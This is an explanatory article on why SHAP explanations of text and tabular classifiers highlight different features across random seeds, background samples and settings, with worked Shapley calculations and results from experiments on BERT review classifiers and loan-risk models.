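# Why SHAP can highlight different words for the same text and the same model

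## What SHAP calculates when it highlights a word

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing that output among the parts of the input. For a text classifier, which sorts texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews, the parts are words or pieces of words. SHAP gives each part a score, which software usually shows as coloured highlighting over the text. The scores are Shapley values, which come from a rule in 1950s game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and showed that six earlier explanation methods share its basic form.

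Several versions of SHAP need only the model's outputs, so people can use them on commercial systems whose inner workings are closed. Two people can run SHAP on the same text and classifier and get different highlighted words without either making a mistake, because they can choose different settings for the calculation. Some settings change what the scores mean, while others change only how accurately the software calculates them.

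### From a text to altered copies of it

The software first splits the text into the tokens that the model reads, which can be whole words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. It then makes copies of the text with some tokens hidden in each, runs the classifier on every copy and records the outputs. It uses these outputs to calculate how much each token raised or lowered the model's output. Finally, it colours the tokens. The SHAP library uses red for tokens that raise the output and blue for tokens that lower it.

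The SHAP tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* shows the hiding step on the sentence "I like this movie." The classifier's output for "positive" is 5.16 on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability), or about 99.4%. Replacing "like" and "this" with mask tokens, which are placeholders for unknown words, lowers the output to 0.60, or about 65%. Replacing them with a single ellipsis instead lowers it to 4.22, or about 98.5%. Hiding the same two words therefore lowers the log-odds by 4.56 with mask tokens and by 0.94 with an ellipsis.

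A *coalition* is a subset of the tokens that stays in place while the rest count as missing; in the example above, it was "I", "movie" and the full stop. The *value function* is the rule that assigns a model output to each coalition, and it includes the *replacement*, which is whatever the software puts where a word is missing. A classifier accepts only complete texts, so someone has to supply this rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based explanation.

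### The Shapley formula

Imagine adding the tokens one at a time to an empty text. Each arrival changes the output by some amount, and the amount depends on which tokens are already there: "bad" has one effect in an empty text and another after "not". A token's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the tokens could arrive. For a text with the set of tokens $N$, of which there are $n$, the value of token $i$ is

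$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ runs over every coalition without token $i$, $|S|$ is the number of tokens in it, and $v$ is the value function. The term in square brackets is the change in output when token $i$ joins the coalition. The weight in front is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the tokens of $S$ join before $i$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a firm whose profit depends on who comes to work. An employee's share of the profit is the weighted average of the extra profit the firm makes when that employee joins each possible group of colleagues.

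The scores of a text always sum to the output for the full text minus the *base value*, the output when no token is in place:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$$

When tokens are added in any one order, the changes in the output add up to the difference between the base value and the full output. Averaging over orders preserves this total, so the tokens' scores add up to the same difference. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They add two more conditions: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero, and a token's score must not fall when the model changes so that the token contributes at least as much in every coalition. They prove that only the Shapley values meet all three conditions.

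The proof assumes a fixed rule for turning a coalition into a model input. Each value function has one correct set of scores, so changing the rule changes the value function and gives another set that is equally correct.

### "not bad film", worked in full

Take an invented example, small enough to do by hand. The text is "not bad film" and the output is the probability of a positive verdict. The word "film" never changes anything, so four outputs describe the whole value function:

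| Tokens in place (with or without "film") | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 |

Three tokens can arrive in six orders. The cells below give the change in output at the moment each token arrives.

| Order of arrival | "not" | "bad" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| not, film, bad | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| film, not, bad | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
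| bad, not, film | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **+0.3** | **0** | **0** |

The exact scores are therefore +0.3 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0 for "film". They sum to 0.3, which is the full output of 0.8 minus the base value of 0.5.

A highlighted version of this text would show "not" in red and leave the other two words blank. This would be correct but easy to misread, because a blank word may be one that the classifier ignores or one whose effects cancel, and the two look the same in a SHAP plot. The classifier's output never depends on "film", while "bad" scores zero because it lowers the output by 0.4 in half the orders and raises it by 0.4 in the other half. Removing "bad" from the full text lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4.

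### Why long texts get estimates

Each token is either in place or missing, so a text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ coalitions. Three tokens give 8 and twenty give 1,048,576. At an assumed speed of a thousand model runs a second, twenty tokens would take about 17 minutes, thirty tokens 12 days and forty tokens 35 years. Running every coalition for a film review of a few hundred words is therefore impractical. A general shortcut also seems unlikely. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* that computing Shapley values is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids this rapid growth in all cases.

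Software therefore runs the model on only some coalitions and estimates the scores from those. The simplest method draws some orders at random and averages over only those. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, uses fewer model runs by fitting a weighted linear regression to the outputs on sampled coalitions.

In the invented example, a small sample can give very wrong scores. Suppose the software draws only one order. If "not" arrives before "bad", the estimate is −0.1 for "not" and +0.4 for "bad", so the plot shows "bad" in strong red and "not" in faint blue. If "bad" arrives first, the estimate is +0.7 for "not" and −0.4 for "bad", so "not" is red and "bad" is blue. Both pairs of scores sum to the correct total of 0.3, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are right.

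Averaging over more orders reduces this error, but halving it takes four times as many orders. In the example, the typical error in the score of "not" is 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of orders, which is 0.04 with a hundred orders and 0.004 with ten thousand.

### Choices that define the target and choices that affect the estimate

The *target* is the set of exact Shapley values for one fully specified value function. The *estimate* is the approximation to it that a limited calculation returns. Chen and colleagues use much the same division to sort 24 SHAP-like algorithms, asking of each how it removes a feature and how it then estimates the values. For text, the main settings fall out like this:

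| Setting | What it decides | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | What stands where a word is missing | Target |
| Background sample | Which other examples supply values for missing features | Target |
| Grouping | Which tokens come and go together | Target |
| Output scale | Whether the scores divide a probability, log-odds or something else | Target |
| Evaluation budget | How many altered inputs the model runs on | Estimate |
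| Sampling scheme | How the software picks coalitions | Estimate |
| Seed | Which random samples it draws | Estimate |

The table slightly oversimplifies the role of the budget. Partition SHAP, the library's usual method for text, splits credit down a tree of word groups, and the budget also limits how finely it divides the text.

Even the original definition allowed more than one target. Lundberg and Lee defined the value of a coalition as the model's expected output given the features present. This expectation is hard to compute, so they suggested treating the missing features as independent of the known ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are mutually independent. Words in a sentence are not, since "not" makes some next words far more likely than others. Work on text tends to use cruder replacements for missing words. Yang and colleagues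 follow a common practice and insert a padding token, a filler normally used to make texts equal in length, while the SHAP library lets the user choose the replacement.

Chen and colleagues give an example that uses a table of personal data instead of text. A linear model uses height, weight and gender, and a missing feature is set to zero. If the table codes "male" as 0, a man's gender gets a score of 0. If it codes "male" as 1, and the model is rewritten to give identical predictions, the same man's gender gets a score of −10. Neither score contains any estimation error. They differ because zero stands for a man in the first coding and a woman in the second, so the two scores come from different comparisons.

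The output scale also affects how SHAP highlights "not bad film". If we convert the four probabilities to log-odds and repeat the calculation, "not" gets about +1.59 and "bad" gets −0.20. Both results are exact, but "bad" is blank on the probability scale and faintly blue on the log-odds scale.

*Run-to-run variation* is the difference between explanations made with the same settings but different random draws. *Setting dependence* is the difference that remains after all randomness is removed, because someone changed a setting. Using more random draws reduces run-to-run variation but not setting dependence. Someone who sees two conflicting highlights of one text therefore needs to know whether both came from the same value function. If they did, more draws will bring the highlights together; otherwise, more draws will only give a more precise estimate of how they differ.

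### From scores to colours

The library's tutorial also explains a film review, cut to its first 500 characters. The reviewer complains of "cheap cardboard sets" and "stilted dialogues", yet the classifier gives a 0.924 probability of a positive verdict. The base value is 0.437, so the scores must add up to 0.487. The word "good" contributes more than half of that, with a score of +0.268. The next highest scores are 0.059 for "sci" (from "good sci-fi" near the end), 0.058 for "to good" and 0.055 for "but". Turning these scores into a picture takes a few more steps, which can change the picture even when the scores stay the same.

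Merging tokens is one of them. Models often process a word as several tokens, and the plot can join tokens into a chunk. According to the guide to SHAP's *text plot*, the value shown for a chunk is the sum of its tokens' values. In the guide's example, another film review, "lovable" consists of two tokens with a combined score of 2.385, second only to "But" with 2.49. If the plot showed the average per token instead, "lovable" would score about 1.19 and drop to fourth, also behind "impressive" and "is".

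Colour scaling also affects how strongly a word is highlighted. By default, SHAP scales the colours by the largest absolute score in the text, so "good" (0.268) gets the deepest red and "sci" (0.059) gets a tint 22% as strong. If the largest score were half as big, the tint for "sci" would be twice as strong. Texts plotted together share one colour range, so a high score in one text can make the others paler. The text highlighter in DIANNA, another explanation library, uses a fixed range from −1 to 1 by default, which would make "good" pale and "sci" almost invisible.

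Many displays also show only the *k* highest-scored words. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compared a fixed *k* with one chosen for each sentence from the pattern of its scores, using a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. With a fixed *k*, methods that alter the input and one simple gradient method agreed best with other methods and with human annotators on most measures. That advantage disappeared when *k* varied by sentence, so the choice of *k* had affected which methods seemed to agree.

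With a cut-off, a small estimation error can also change which words are highlighted when their scores are nearly tied. In the "cheap cardboard sets" review, a top-three display would show "good", "sci" and "to good", and leave out "but". The gap between third and fourth place is 0.003, less than 1% of the rise that the scores divide up. If the score for "but" increased by 0.004, it would replace one of the three. In a plot with graded colours, the same increase would be about 1.5% of the full colour strength, too little to notice.

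### Measuring how far two explanations agree

Looking at two coloured texts side by side is a poor way to compare them, and most studies use numbers. Take two invented explanations of the same review, each listing five words from highest score to lowest:

- Explanation A: dull, slow, cast, plot, music
- Explanation B: slow, dull, plot, cast, music

**Rank correlation** (Spearman's measure) compares the two orders as a whole. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. Without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a word's two ranks and $n$ is the number of words. Four words each move by one place between A and B, so the sum of $d^2$ is 4 and the correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

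**Top-k overlap** counts how many of the *k* highest-scored words the explanations share. The top three are "dull", "slow" and "cast" in A, and "slow", "dull" and "plot" in B, so the overlap is two out of three.

**Jaccard distance** is one minus the fraction of distinct words across two sets that appear in both. The two top-three sets share two words and contain four distinct words in all, so the distance is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. The distance ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no words in common. Unlike top-k overlap, it still works when one explanation highlights three words and the other seven.

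All of these depend on how the comparison is set up. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that a low *k* can leave out important tokens and a high one artificially raises agreement. For example, two explanations that picked words at random would on average share 5% of their top five in a text of a hundred words, and 50% of their top ten in a text of twenty. The treatment of negative scores also matters. In the "cheap cardboard sets" review, fifth place goes to "love sci" (0.045) if only positive scores count, and to "who" (−0.049) if scores are ranked by size regardless of sign.

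Rank correlation is sensitive to tiny differences in score, because these can reorder the words. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) illustrates this with a toy sentiment example and proposes using Pearson's correlation instead, which compares the scores themselves. Suppose a second run on the "cheap cardboard sets" review changes two of the four leading scores, lowering "sci" from 0.059 to 0.056 and raising "but" from 0.055 to 0.059, while "good" and "to good" stay the same. Rank correlation over the four falls to 0.2, but Pearson's correlation stays above 0.99.

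The better measure depends on what the reader sees. Pearson's correlation suits a plot that shades words by score, because the two plots would look alike. It overstates the agreement if the reader sees only a list of top words, because a top-two list would have changed from "good" and "sci" to "good" and "but". People who use explanations often care about order. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that practitioners consider two explanations different when the features that interest them change places. Yang and colleagues report both rank correlation and the overlap of the top five and top ten words, which is sensible for long texts. Most words in a long review have scores close to zero, so their order is nearly arbitrary, and this can lower the rank correlation even when two explanations pick out the same top words.

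## One restaurant review explained with two random seeds

Yang and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP twice on the same Yelp review. The classifier was BERT, a language model, further trained to sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative. Each run used 200 altered copies of the review, with padding tokens in place of the missing words. Only the random seed differed, so the software made different copies each time. The darkest colours in the two heatmaps fell on clearly different sets of tokens.

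Both runs estimate the same Shapley values, so the whole difference between their heatmaps is run-to-run variation. The heatmaps are so far apart that they cannot both be close to those values. They differ this much even though Kernel SHAP, at this budget, took about 3.5 seconds per review on an A100, a graphics processor for data centres. That is more than 150 times as long as classifying a review once.

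### Five seeds for every text

One pair of heatmaps might not be typical, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 500 texts from each of two datasets. Yelp-Polarity contains reviews labeled positive or negative. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers used a publicly available BERT model for each task and calculated the scores with Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch models.

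They explained each text with five seeds at every budget and compared every pair of runs. The experiments took more than 2,000 hours on one A100. The table gives the average rank correlation, the average number of top-five tokens that two runs share, and the time for one explanation.

| Method and budget | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: top-5 overlap | Yelp: seconds | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: top-5 overlap | MNLI: seconds |
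|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.4 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.5 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orderings | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.1 |

Yang and colleagues say the first three budgets are the usual ones in published work. They added a budget of 8,000 samples to see how stable Kernel SHAP could get. With 200 samples, two runs on a Yelp review shared about one of their top five tokens. With 25 samples, the order of the tokens in one run was almost unrelated to their order in the next.

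Yang and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.40, which statisticians often call moderate, as the minimum for an acceptable explanation. On Yelp, the correlation is just below that even with 2,000 samples. The minimum is also lenient, because two runs with that many samples still disagree on about half of the top five words. All the figures are averages over many texts, so some reviews will have had much steadier explanations than the averages in the table, and others less steady ones.

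### How Kernel SHAP turns samples into scores

Kernel SHAP treats the scores as the unknowns in a regression. For a text of $n$ tokens it works like this:

1. Run the model on the full text and on the text with every token missing. The difference between the two outputs is the total that the scores must add up to.
2. Draw a coalition at random, with probabilities given by the Shapley kernel (below).
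3. Replace the tokens outside the coalition, run the model on the result and record the output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
5. Find the scores that best reproduce all the recorded outputs, on the assumption that each output is the base value plus the scores of the tokens in place.

The *Shapley kernel* is the weight that Lundberg and Lee derived for a coalition $S$:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

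Here $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions with $|S|$ tokens. The weight is infinite when no token or every token is in place, since the denominator is then zero. In practice the software handles those two cases as fixed conditions, which is why step 1 comes first. With $m$ sampled coalitions $S_1, \dots, S_m$, the last step then solves

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{k=1}^{m}\Bigl[v(S_k) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S_k}\phi_i\Bigr]^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$$

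Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting the regression to every coalition, each with its kernel weight, instead of a sample would give exactly the Shapley values. This result is the reason for using a regression, in which each model run helps determine the scores of all the tokens.

The invented text "not bad film" from the previous section has exact scores of +0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad" and "film". It has six coalitions besides the empty and the full text, and with three tokens the kernel gives all six the same weight. A fit to the model's outputs for all six returns the exact scores.

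Now suppose the budget allows only two samples, and the software happens to draw "not" alone and "bad" alone. Adding "not" to the empty text lowers the output by 0.1, and adding "bad" instead lowers it by 0.4, so the regression gives them scores of −0.1 and −0.4. The three scores must add up to 0.3, so "film" gets +0.8. It would have the deepest colour in the plot, even though the classifier ignores it.

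### What 200 samples leave out

A text of 100 words has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ coalitions. Just 100 of them keep a single word, and another 100 leave out a single word. There are 4,950 that keep exactly two words and as many that leave out exactly two. From the kernel we can work out how a sample would typically be spread over the different sizes:

| Words in place | Number of coalitions | Share of samples | Expected in 200 samples | Expected in 2,000 samples |
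|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 99 | 200 | 19.5% | 39 | 390 |
| 2 or 98 | 9,900 | 9.9% | 20 | 197 |
| 3 or 97 | 323,400 | 6.6% | 13 | 133 |
| 4 to 96 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 64.0% | 128 | 1,280 |

The kernel favours very small and very large coalitions. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, explain that these coalitions have more influence on the Shapley values, but regard the exact choice of probabilities as a rule of thumb. Even so, 200 samples are so few that, for about two-thirds of the words, the software never runs the model on the word alone or on the text with only that word removed. It has to infer those words' scores from copies in which many words change together.

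With 2,000 samples, SHAP draws most of the coalitions that keep or leave out one word, but at most 2% of those that keep or leave out two. With a different seed, it draws a different set of two-word coalitions.

The two seeds give different scores because words interact in BERT and the sample of coalitions is too small to average out those interactions. For example, the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is present. A regression that assigns each word one fixed score cannot reproduce both effects, so it fits a compromise that depends on which coalitions were sampled. If each word always had the same effect, the output would be a plain sum, and any 99 suitably different coalitions would determine every score exactly, even with nearly all the others missing.

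Software can choose its samples more carefully. Musco and Witter report that the SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP includes every coalition of a given size when the budget is large enough, and that it runs the model on each sampled coalition together with its complement (all the other words). *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that this pairing makes the estimates converge significantly faster. Yang and colleagues used Captum, so their correlations may not hold for the SHAP library at the same budget.

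### Sampling whole orderings

The last row of the first table shows *permutation sampling*, which draws random word orders and averages over them. That row uses 25 orderings. A Kernel SHAP sample takes one model run, but an ordering takes about one run per word because the method records the output after each word is added. Twenty-five orderings of a 100-word text therefore take about 2,500 runs. On both datasets, the 25 orderings took longer than 8,000 Kernel SHAP samples.

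With that much compute, permutation sampling gave a rank correlation of 0.84 on Yelp, against 0.63 for Kernel SHAP with 8,000 samples. But for the top five tokens, which a reader would notice first, two Kernel SHAP runs shared 3.73 on average and two permutation runs shared 3.41.

A likely reason is that the correlation over a whole review depends heavily on the many words that hardly matter. Permutation sampling gives these words scores near zero in every ordering because adding them barely changes the output. In the invented example, "film" gets exactly zero from any ordering, while the two-sample regression gave it +0.8. Permutation sampling therefore ranks unimportant words more consistently, but this doesn't make the top five more consistent.

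"Not bad film" also shows how fast averages over sampled orderings settle. As before, "not" gets −0.1 and "bad" gets +0.4 if "not" comes before "bad" in the ordering. Otherwise, "not" gets +0.7 and "bad" gets −0.4. Ten random orderings therefore behave like ten coin tosses. If "not" comes first in seven of them, the averages are 0.14 for "not" and 0.16 for "bad", so "bad" wrongly ranks above "not".

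The probability that "not" arrives first in at least seven of ten orderings is about 17%, so two people who each run the calculation with ten orderings would disagree about the top word about 28% of the time. With 100 orderings, "bad" would rank first only if "not" arrived first at least 69 times, which has a probability of about 0.01%.

The colour of "bad" takes much longer to settle. Its exact score is zero, but ten orderings give zero only when they split five and five, which happens about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the seed determines whether the word is red or blue. With 100 orderings, it is still coloured in 92% of runs, though usually faintly.

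### How many samples would be enough

To judge how much taking more samples helps, we can treat each run's scores as the exact scores plus random error. The correlation between two runs is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between words. On Yelp, a correlation of 0.37 at 2,000 samples would mean that 63% of the variation is error.

Four times as many samples should cut the variance of the error to a quarter. That predicts a correlation of $0.37 / (0.37 + 0.63/4)$, or about 0.70, at 8,000 samples, and Yang and colleagues measured 0.63. For MNLI the same formula predicts 0.81, and they measured 0.76. The rule is meant for ordinary correlation rather than rank correlation and slightly overestimates both results, but it gives the right order of magnitude. Extrapolating from the 8,000-sample result gives at least 42,000 samples for a rank correlation of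 0.9 on Yelp, or about 11 minutes per review at the speed they report.

Two runs agree less with each other than each does with the exact scores, because both runs contain error. Yang and colleagues used the scores from 25 orderings as a stand-in for the exact ones. On Yelp, Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the stand-in, while two such runs had a correlation of 0.37 with each other. With 200 samples, the figures were 0.24 and 0.16. A low correlation between seeds therefore exaggerates the error in each run, though at 200 samples that error is still large.

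More samples do move the scores towards the right answer. Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier work that Kernel SHAP has no noticeable systematic error, the kind that averaging can't remove, once the number of samples is moderate. Its estimates scatter around the correct values, and the scatter narrows as the number of samples grows.

### Why longer texts fare worse

Yang and colleagues sorted the texts by length and found that, in both datasets, agreement between seeds had already dropped markedly at 20 tokens and generally kept falling as texts got longer. This probably explains much of the gap between the two datasets in the first table, since a Yelp review is usually much longer than a pair of MNLI sentences.

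Part of the reason is that a longer text has more scores to estimate. Two hundred samples give the regression ten outputs per score for a 20-token sentence, but only one per score for a 200-token review. The scores must also add up to a fixed total. If the words of a text together raise the output by 0.5, the average score is 0.025 with 20 tokens and 0.0025 with 200. The gaps between neighbouring words in the ranking shrink accordingly, so a much smaller error can swap them.

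Yang and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that single words and short phrases can decide a text's label, so the samples have to include them, but any particular phrase is less likely to appear in the samples as the text grows. As stated, this cannot be quite right for Kernel SHAP, because the kernel's probabilities imply that two given words, such as "not" and "bad", are both present in 36% of the samples for a 20-word text and 40% for a 100-word text.

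The share of samples that keep only one of the words "not" and "bad" falls from 28% to 19%. Only these samples show how to divide the credit between the two, because a sample that keeps or removes both gives information only about their combined credit. In a longer text, more of the other words also change from one sample to the next, which makes the effect of any pair harder to isolate.

For tables of data, too, the errors of sampling methods grow with the number of features, as Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) note in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*. Chen and colleagues isolated one cause by adding 100 features that had no effect on the model's output to a diabetes dataset with 10 features. The exact scores of the original features could not change, but the estimates approached them more slowly.

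A long review contains many tokens, such as commas and articles, that act like those empty columns. Chen and colleagues found that the added columns did the least harm to methods that devote more of the budget to features whose contributions vary a lot. Kernel SHAP with paired coalitions converged fastest on tables with 10 and 79 features, but two of these adaptive methods converged faster on a table with 280. The models were collections of decision trees, which may combine features quite differently from BERT, so the adaptive methods could start to converge faster at a different number of features for text.

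### A small average error can hide a different ranking

Researchers often compare two sets of scores by their mean squared error, which is the squared difference between a token's two scores, averaged over all tokens. This error can be low even when one run ranks the tokens in exactly the reverse order of the other. For example, if every score in both runs lies between −0.05 and +0.05, the mean squared error cannot exceed 0.01, whatever the rankings.

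In the Yelp experiment the two measures came apart badly:

| Method and budget | Mean squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orderings | 0.01 | 0.84 |

The ranking from 25 samples is the least stable but has the lowest mean squared error. Anyone who chose the number of samples by that error alone would conclude that 25 was best and 200 far worse.

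Yang and colleagues do not explain the jump at 200 samples, but it may come from the regression. Once the total is fixed, a text of $n$ tokens has $n-1$ free scores, and the regression needs at least that many suitably different coalitions to have a single solution. *Shapley Values* (2025), which measures how Kernel SHAP's error depends on sample size, uses only samples that meet this condition. With 25 samples, no text of more than 26 tokens can meet it, so infinitely many sets of scores fit the outputs equally well. A common convention, which Musco and Witter also adopt, is to pick the set with the smallest sum of squares. This keeps all the scores small, so the scores from two runs cannot differ by much even if the runs rank the tokens quite differently.

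When the number of samples is close to the number of tokens, the regression may have only one solution, with no extra model outputs to average out the effects of interactions. Individual scores can then become very large. For example, if the only sample from "not bad film" is "not" alone, the smallest solution is −0.1 for "not" and +0.2 for each of the other words. Adding "bad" alone as a second sample gives the earlier scores of −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and +0.8 for "film". The mean squared distance from the exact scores rises from 0.08 to 0.32, even though the software has used more information.

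If this is what happened on Yelp, the error should peak at a different budget for texts of a different length, which would be easy to test. Whatever the cause, two runs can highlight different words even when the mean squared error between them is low.

### What carries over to newer models

These results date from 2023 and come only from BERT models. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a doctoral dissertation (Yang, 2026), reprints the experiment, so it is not independent evidence for these results.

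The coalition counts and the kernel's probabilities depend only on the number of tokens, so they apply to any model, but the size of the error also depends on the model. A classifier that reacts to words almost independently would give steady scores with far fewer samples than BERT needed, and one that relies more on combinations of words would need more. The 0.16 for Yelp is therefore a poor forecast for a current language model, which could do better or worse.

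People still tend to use few samples to save compute, especially with larger models. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applied SHAP to language models such as Gemma-2-9B, which classified financial records from tables, using permutation sampling with only four orderings. For a loan dataset with 21 features and five background examples to fill in the missing values, this comes to 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 model calls per explanation. The paper estimates that Kernel SHAP would have needed about five times as many.

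Four orderings may be enough for a table with 21 columns. The BERT experiment gives a rough idea of how well so few orderings work for text. On Yelp, scores from three orderings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the scores from 25, and scores from five had 0.69. On MNLI, the correlations were 0.47 for three orderings and 0.55 for five.

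## A loan refusal explained with different background samples

The two runs on the restaurant review filled every gap with the same padding token, so they had the same target. A table of personal data has no padding token. A column for age or savings must hold a real value, which SHAP usually copies from other people's rows. These rows form the background sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing them.

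One example is a loan applicant from German Credit, a public dataset of 988 borrowers with 16 features each. An FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, gives a probability of 0.94 that this applicant is a bad credit risk. In one run of Kernel SHAP, the three highest-scored features were the credit amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another run on the same applicant and model, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. The applicant might respond to the first list by asking for a smaller loan, and to the second by building up savings before borrowing.

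Hwang and colleagues ran the explanation five times, each time with 100 new background rows:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
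| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

No two of the five runs had the same top three features. This applicant is an extreme case, though. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

### Five backgrounds for each person

To get the output for a coalition such as credit amount and length of loan, the software keeps those two values and copies the other 14 from a background row. It runs the model on the result, does the same with every other background row and averages the outputs. For an input $x$, a model $f$ and background rows $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the value function is

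$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_S, z_{k,\bar S})$$

where $x_S$ are the values kept from the input and $z_{k,\bar S}$ are the values that row $k$ supplies for everything else.

Hwang and colleagues applied this to four datasets and five kinds of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (which also combines many trees) and two neural networks. They used 100 background rows because SHAP's own tutorials commonly do. For every person in the test data they made five explanations with different background seeds and compared all ten pairs. These are the results for the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn backgrounds:

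| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

Models trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset predict whether a borrower will fall seriously behind on payments within two years. For 67.7% of the borrowers, the five runs did not all agree on the most important feature. On the two small datasets, by contrast, the top feature usually stayed the same, and most changes happened lower in the list.

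With randomly drawn backgrounds, the FT-Transformer had the highest share of pairs with different top three features on all four datasets. Across the five models and three ways of sampling background rows, the share on Give Me Some Credit ranged from 10% to 65%. Explanations were often less stable for neural networks than for tree models, but this depended on the dataset.

### Small changes in score, different top features

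Hwang and colleagues also compared the sizes of the scores in two explanations. To get a distance, they squared the difference for each feature, added the squares and took the square root. They called a distance large if it exceeded what they would expect from two random ways of dividing a total of 0.4 among the features, which their formula puts at about 0.125 for ten features. With 100 rows, the share of pairs above this limit rounded to 0% for every dataset and model in their main comparison.

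Someone who looked only at this distance would conclude that the explanations were stable. Part of the reason is that a tiny change in score can reorder the list, as with the near-tied words in the "cheap cardboard sets" review. The limit is also lenient, because the total of 0.4 is an average across datasets and many individual explanations have much smaller totals. Two explanations whose scores add up to 0.06 each, ignoring signs, could not exceed the limit even if they had no feature in common.

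Near ties don't explain all the changes in the refused applicant's feature rankings either. Existing credits scored about 0.004 in at least three of the five runs, but about twenty times as much (0.084) in another, where it ranked second.

Even a confident prediction can have an unsteady explanation. Explanations generally varied more when the predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 than when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9. On Give Me Some Credit, however, several models had less steady rankings for the confident predictions. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the scores in such cases are small and close together, so slight changes reorder them. Only 6.7% of borrowers in that dataset fell behind, so a predicted risk of 3% is close to the average, and the scores add up to a difference of only a few percentage points.

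### Whether the background was the only thing that changed

The refused applicant's five explanations may differ because of the coalitions Kernel SHAP sampled as well as the background. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, of which Kernel SHAP ran at most 1,024. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed setting had no effect on which coalitions were sampled, so they could not hold that sample fixed while they changed the background. They therefore do not attribute all the variation they measured to the background.

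The problem should be much smaller for the other three datasets. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions and eight have 256, so Kernel SHAP could run all of them and didn't need to sample. This suggests that the 42.9% for Give Me Some Credit comes from the background rows alone.

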